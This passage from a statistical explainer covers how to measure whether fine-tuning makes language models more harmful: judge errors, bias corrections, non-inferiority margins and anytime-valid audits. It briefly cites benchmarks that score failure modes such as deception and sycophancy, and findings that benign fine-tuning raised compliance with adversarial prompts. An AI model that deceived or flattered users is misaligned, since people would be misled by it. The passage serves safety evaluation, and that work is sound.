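- fine-tuned model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.076 = 11.7%

Harm seems to have nearly doubled. A two-sided 5% test would find an increase in about 46% of evaluations with 200 separate prompts per model, and in about 99% with 1,000. Pairing, permutation tests and skew corrections don't protect against this, because the judged scores really have changed.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe an example of this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Their main judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to reply with one letter or with "true" or "false", and some of the fine-tuned models replied to the safety prompts in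 the same way. Llama Guard labeled many of the one-character replies unsafe, although they could hardly help anyone do harm.

After training on ARC, the most accurate version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harm rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for its baseline. After training on each of the other three datasets with checkable answers, its rate fell to between 5% and 14%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 35.8% after training on ARC, compared with 6.8% for the baseline. Some of the flagged answers may have been harmful, but across checkpoints of the smaller Qwen model, the harm rate rose as the text became less coherent, as measured by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly.

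Judges can also disagree about coherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with both Llama Guard and SORRY-Bench's own judge, which labels whether an answer fulfills the request. For the smallest Llama model, the harm rate fell between the first and fifth epochs under Llama Guard but rose under the SORRY-Bench judge, so a tester could have reported either trend. The judges may both be right, since an answer can respond to an unsafe request without giving dangerous help. The tester has to decide whether to measure compliance or dangerous help before choosing the judge.

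The choice of prompts had a similar effect. After training on math problems, the larger Llama model was safer than its baseline on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from another benchmark.

A judge can be consistently wrong about incoherent text, and running it again doesn't reveal such errors. In the validation by Schreiber and Goldstein, a judge gave 94% of answers the same score when it rated them again, but it agreed only moderately with a second judge.

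As a precaution, the tester can measure coherence separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to harm rates. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one category for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful elements, so a garbled but dangerous answer isn't recorded as mere gibberish. The tester can then count harmless gibberish as zero harm and report its share. Dropping all incoherent answers raises the same problem as dropping refusals, because fine-tuning changes how many answers remain.

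### Corrections that use human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from epidemiology, solves the equation for the observed rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for language-model judges and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the corrected estimate. In the example of incoherent answers, the correction gives (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5% for the baseline and (0.117 − 0.076)/0.824 = 5% for the fine-tuned model, so the false increase disappears.

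This works only with separate error rates for each model. A tester who labeled only baseline answers and used the resulting error rates for both models would estimate (0.117 − 0.02)/0.88 = 11% for the fine-tuned model. The false increase would grow from 5.3 to 6.0 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from shared error rates grows as the denominator shrinks. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

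Fiedler also tests an alternative called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. For each model it calculates

estimated true rate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the labeled sample).

The labeled sample must be a random selection of the model's answers. The two judge rates then have the same expected value, so the second term averages zero however biased the judge is. It only adjusts for a labeled sample that happens to contain unusually many or few answers of the kind the judge flags. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance, and is approximately

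λ = J × true rate × (1 − true rate) / (observed rate × (1 − observed rate)).

For the fine-tuned model in the example, λ is 0.38. Suppose people label 200 of its answers and find 6% harmful, while the judge flags 13% of those 200 and 11.7% of all answers. The estimated harm rate is 0.06 + 0.38 × (0.117 − 0.13), or 5.5%. Because harm is rare and the judge's false positives are common, most of the information comes from the human labels. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would reduce the variance by only about 31%, which is equivalent to labeling 45% more answers by hand.

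Fiedler compared the methods on multiple-choice questions, where the true accuracy is known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
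|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error in an estimate that was already wrong, and its interval did not reveal the error. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. On math questions, the models were almost equal and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points with this judge, while PPI++ showed no significant difference. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) and J for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between models.

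The comparison used two unrelated models and a knowledge test, so the errors may differ in size for harm scores. But fine-tuning can change the style and coherence of answers enough to raise the same concern.

For a paired evaluation, the tester can choose prompts at random, have people label both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and apply PPI++ to the differences. The same formula works for graded scores, with means in place of rates. When harmful answers are rare, a precise estimate of the judge's sensitivity requires many labels. If 5% of answers are harmful, 200 random labels per model will include about ten harmful answers, and an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a standard error of more than nine percentage points.

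## Deciding whether a detected change matters

Even with shared prompts, several training seeds and an accurate judge, a p-value isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, because the p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the change.

Suppose the harm rate rises from 5% to 5.25%, and the tester has 100,000 separate prompts for each model. The two-sided p-value is about 0.01, although the fine-tuned model gives only one extra harmful answer per 400 prompts. Suppose instead that the rate rises from 5% to 8% with 200 prompts per model. The p-value is 0.22, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.8 to +7.8 percentage points, so the harm rate could have more than doubled. A tester who looked only at significance would flag the first model and clear the second.

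The smaller change may still matter. If a service received a million such requests a day, it would give 2,500 more harmful answers daily. The tester has to decide how much added harm is negligible and then test whether the change is smaller than that.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test starts from the null hypothesis that fine-tuning added at least as much harm as the tolerance, Δ. If d is the observed increase in harm and SE its standard error, the model passes when

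(d − Δ)/SE < −1.96.

A non-inferiority test passes a model only if the upper limit of the 95% interval for added harm lies below Δ, the largest acceptable increase. A Type I error in this test means passing a model that is too harmful, and its nominal rate is 2.5%. A small evaluation gives a wide interval, which makes the test harder to pass, but also makes a standard test for a difference less likely to detect an increase in harm.

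An equivalence test also requires the lower confidence limit to lie above −Δ, so a model that became much safer would not pass. It suits testers who want to confirm that behavior stayed the same. The test combines two one-sided tests, and neither needs a stricter significance level, because the true change can't be both above Δ and below −Δ.

Both methods are common in drug trials, where a new drug may be acceptable if it is not much worse than an existing one. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the trial protocol, then checking that the whole 95% interval lies on the right side of it.

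Suppose the baseline and fine-tuned models answer the same n = 2,000 prompts, a judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. As in McNemar's test, let b be the number of prompts where only the fine-tuned model's answer is harmful, and c the number where only the baseline's is. The increase in the rate of harmful answers is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

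| b | c | Added harm, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | pass |
| 40 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | pass |
| 70 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | undecided |
| 100 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 to 4.6 | fail |

The model with an added harm of 1.0 points passes even though the increase is statistically significant. YHEC (2021), a British health economics consultancy, describes the same situation in drug trials, where a new treatment is statistically inferior but the difference is not clinically significant. The 1.5-point increase is also statistically significant, but the data can't show whether it exceeds the tolerance. With 200 prompts and counts of 5 and 4, the added harm would again be 0.5 points, but the interval would run from −2.4 to 3.4, so the verdict would be undecided instead of pass.

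For graded scores on separate prompts, a model that added no harm has an 80% chance of passing if the number of prompts per model is about

7.85 × (varX + varY) / Δ².

In the two-model example, where the means are equal and the variances add up to 0.05, a tolerance of 0.02 requires about 980 prompts per model, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 3,900.

When fine-tuning adds a few severe answers, the skewness error in Welch's test makes the upper limit of its interval too low. Suppose 7% of the fine-tuned scores in the two-model example were 1, making the added harm exactly 0.02. With 200 prompts per model and a tolerance of 0.02, the model would pass under Welch's interval in about 5% of evaluations, twice the nominal rate. A bootstrap-t or skew-corrected interval is therefore a better choice.

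A tolerance for the mean score doesn't tightly limit the share of severe answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.02 would let almost 2% of answers change from harmless to maximally harmful. A tester who cares about severe answers needs a separate tolerance for their rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent prompts with no severe answers, by the 3/n rule.

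### Where a tolerance comes from

Statistics can't determine how large a change to tolerate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires both clinical and statistical justification for the tolerance and says that no rule covers every clinical situation. For a language model, a developer could start from expected use. If a service gives a million answers a day to prompts like those in the evaluation, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would allow up to 1,000 more harmful answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the answers are and what the fine-tuning achieves.

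The tolerance is much less useful if the tester chooses it after seeing the results, because the tester can then make it wide enough for any model to pass. *PRISM* (2026) compares variants of a method for steering tool-using language models and reports that five differences lie within ±7 percentage points. A reviewer suggested this margin after the researchers had inspected the main results. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

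Another approach is to measure how much the scores vary for reasons the tester already accepts. Richter and colleagues set one tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, changed the rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and allowed longer answers.

For translation, the tolerance was based on the distance between prompts with and without worked examples. It was 0.0072 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.0604 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's average translation score was 0.079 without examples, while a multilingual model scored 0.123. Yet the test found no difference beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts each. The worked examples had improved the larger model's translations so much that the tolerance covered another improvement of about the same size. A tolerance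 based on ordinary variation can therefore be far too wide if that variation is large.

### A floor from benign fine-tunes

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, base a minimum effect size on harmless fine-tuning. In their benchmark, forecasters predict whether a dataset will make a model worse on any of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy, so the benchmark needs a rule for when a model has become worse. For each failure mode, the researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each. Every question has one misaligned option, and the score is the share of answers in which the model chooses it.

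They count a failure mode as having emerged only if the result meets two conditions:

1. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 200 paired questions gives a p-value below 0.05.
2. The mean increase exceeds a floor, τ = μ̂ + Kσ̂.

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model's score after six benign fine-tunes, on questions about astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. Suppose the six changes are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.29, so with K = 3 the floor is about 1.1 points. An increase of 0.8 points is below the floor and would not count, however small its p-value.

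The second condition is necessary because the significance test is very sensitive. According to Chen and colleagues, an increase of about half a percentage point can be significant with 200 questions. If five of those questions each gained one misaligned answer in 20 and the rest did not change, the mean would rise by only 0.125 percentage points, but the exact p-value would still be 1/32, or about 0.03.

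They choose K separately for each model. They split the six benign fine-tunes into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, estimate the floor from one group, and count false positives in the other. K is the smallest value on a grid from 0.1 to 16 that keeps the average false-positive rate at most 5%.

Six runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the changes are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value is 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate with six runs, and 0.52 to 6.3 times with three. A K chosen using groups of three runs is therefore larger than necessary for six. For normal data, a 5% false-positive rate needs a K of about 3.4 with three runs and 2.2 with six. Applying 3.4 to all six runs would lower the rate to about 1.3%, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of only 0.76% for their rule. The larger K reduces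 false positives but also misses some real increases in harm.

The floor was more stable in practice than these intervals suggest. When Chen and colleagues dropped the health dataset and recalculated the floors from the other five, only 8 of 426 test labels changed, all from "not emerged" to "emerged".

A more basic objection is that fine-tuning on benign data can make a model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues found this with ordinary instruction data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese after one pass through harmless Portuguese data. If benign fine-tunes typically add 5 points of harm, the floor starts at 5 points, and a new fine-tune that adds 5 points will not count as worse. The rule is reasonable for research on which datasets cause unusual damage.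 For a release decision, the developer also needs a fixed limit on total added harm.

The floor can also be too low, since it is close to zero for very stable models. Outside the benign datasets, 15% of the emerged cases had a mean increase below one percentage point. Chen and colleagues tried adding a fixed minimum of 2 points, which reduced the emerged cases in the test set from 95 to 81.

Even together, the two conditions do not test whether the true increase exceeds the floor, because the significance test compares the increase with zero and the second condition does not account for sampling error. If the true increase equals the floor, the observed increase will exceed it about half the time. The signed-rank test can also miss harm when many scores improve slightly and a few get much worse, as in the paired 17-of-200 case. That problem is probably smaller here, because the models chose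 the misaligned option only about 3% of the time before fine-tuning, so few scores could improve.

### Scaling by the room above the baseline

A 5-point increase may mean something different for a behavior that was already common. Domingues and colleagues divide each increase by the room left above the baseline rate:

scaled shift = (new rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate).

A rise from 5% to 10% gives 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and a rise from 60% to 65% gives 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. The second counts more than twice as much, although both add the same number of harmful answers.

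The scaling makes shifts in different behaviors more comparable, because each has a maximum of 1. But a moderate increase can produce a large scaled shift when the baseline is high. Deception had baseline rates between 46% and 70%, so the scaled shift of 0.425 for one Gemma model corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues therefore advise interpreting such shifts in light of the limited room for increase, and they also report the raw differences. When the baseline is near zero, as it is for most harm scores, the scaled and raw shifts are almost equal. A tolerance for expected harm should use the raw increase, because it determines how many more harmful answers users receive.

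### Several tests on one comparison

Testing the mean, the relative effect, the spread, the whole distribution and the tail gives five chances of a false alarm. If nothing changed and the five tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Tests on the same scores usually overlap, which tends to lower this probability, and it can't exceed 25% however the tests are related.

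The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 1% for each. Holm's correction has the same guarantee and rejects at least as often. For m tests, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject only the null hypotheses before it.

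Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.30. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the method rejects the first three null hypotheses. Bonferroni would reject only one, and uncorrected tests would reject four.

Holm's method works even when the tests overlap. If k of the null hypotheses are true, the method can wrongly reject one only if at least one of their k p-values is no larger than 0.05/k. The probability of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

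Any correction for multiple tests reduces power. For example, a two-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only 59% power at the 1% level. A tester can avoid this loss by naming one primary test before seeing the scores and running it at the full 5% level. The tester can then report the other results as descriptions or use them as leads for a new evaluation. This works well when the tester knows which change matters most, such as a rise in the exceedance rate. If several kinds of harm would each be a reason to block a release, Holm's correction is safer because it lets the tester treat all of them as formal findings.

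False alarms become more likely with more behaviors as well as more tests. Chen and colleagues test each of their 16 failure modes at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. If nothing changed and the tests were independent, at least one failure mode would still test as significant in 56% of fine-tunes, so they rely on the floor to remove most false alarms.

If a model must pass a non-inferiority test for every measure, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, because an unsafe model would have to pass the test for the measure on which it is unsafe. However, good models fail more often under this rule. With five independent tests and a 90% chance of passing each, a good model passes all five only 59% of the time. Separate claims about individual measures do need a correction. *PRISM* made five equivalence claims and used 98% intervals, which leave 1% in each tail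 instead of 5%.

### Repeated looks during monitoring

A tester who checks the p-value as scores arrive also has several chances of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, a nominal 5% test of the mean rejects a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time. With 20 looks, the rate is about 25%. If the tester keeps collecting data and checking indefinitely, the test will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

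*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in evaluations with language-model judges. It ran an uncorrected z-test after every observation and got false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When there was a real change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change. A properly calibrated classical method controlled the false alarms but missed one subtle change.

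The simplest solution is to fix the number of prompts and test once. For continuous monitoring, a tester can use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate no matter how often the tester checks the results or when they stop. Such tests use the same betting idea as the fixed-sample intervals described earlier. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that betting suits this purpose because the results of successive fair bets can be multiplied without losing validity, whereas ordinary p-values become invalid when the results determine when testing stops.

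### The behavioral-shift audit

Richter and colleagues built an anytime-valid test of whether the distance between two models' score distributions exceeds a tolerance, ε. They define the distance using small neural networks, φ, that turn each score into a number between −q and q, where q is below one half. The distance is the largest difference that any such network can produce between its average output on one model's scores and its average output on the other's.

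The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Set the significance level α, usually 0.05, and the tolerance ε. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Give a new batch of prompts to both models and score the answers from 0 to 1.
3. For each prompt, multiply the capital by (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(fine-tuned score)) / exp(ε). The network φ must come from earlier batches only.
4. If the capital has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test, stop and conclude that the behavior changed by more than the tolerance.
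5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far, so that its bets would have earned as much as possible, and return to step 2.

Suppose the network has learned to assign 0.4 to a score of 0 and −0.4 to a score of 1 (a severe answer), and ε is 0.0038. If both models score 0 on a prompt, the capital falls by about 0.4%. If only the fine-tuned model scores 1, the capital grows by a factor of about 1.8. If this happens on six of 120 prompts, the capital reaches 1.8⁶ / exp(0.0038 × 120), or 21.6, and the audit stops. A real audit needs more prompts because the network has to learn which scores distinguish the models.

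Dividing by exp(ε) provides the error guarantee. If the true distance is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(X) − φ(Y) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). Each bet therefore multiplies the capital by at most 1 on average, whatever the network learned from earlier batches. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, as with the earlier betting intervals.

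To test the audit on toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They took prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored the answers with Perspective API and set the tolerance to zero. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the audit detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It often needed only a few hundred prompts to detect more toxic checkpoints. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts.

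They also audited the five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. With the tolerance of 0.0038 from the changed sampling settings, the audit detected all five in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as they raised the tolerance towards each model's estimated distance from the original. In two settings where the tolerance should have covered the change, the test still rejected in three of the 24 runs. A valid 5% test could produce three or more rejections about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

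The direct comparison with repeated ordinary testing is also weak evidence for the audit. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test run after every 25 prompts gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two models and none for the third, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the audit. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one. The mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to prefer the audit.

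Choosing the tolerance ε is the hardest part in practice. The estimated distance depends on how well the network learns, and for two toxic checkpoints it kept rising until the researchers had used the entire prompt dataset. A tester should therefore estimate ε with the same network, batch size and maximum number of prompts as the audit. The units are also hard to interpret. In the simplest case, where some answers move from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, a distance of 0.0038 means that at least 0.38% of answers moved.

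The guarantee applies to one pair of models. If a developer audits 20 successive checkpoints at the 5% level and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%, so the developer would need a correction across checkpoints. Richter and colleagues suggest a Bonferroni correction for a similar case, in which the tester sets separate tolerances for several behaviors.

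An audit that ends without an alarm may have used too few prompts, so it doesn't show that the model is within the tolerance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops separate tests for the model's hypothesis and the auditor's, and lets the auditor choose prompts based on earlier answers. For mean harm, a tester can instead update a betting interval after every batch and compare it with the tolerance. The model passes once the whole interval is below the tolerance and fails once the whole interval is above it. If the prompts run out first, the result is inconclusive.
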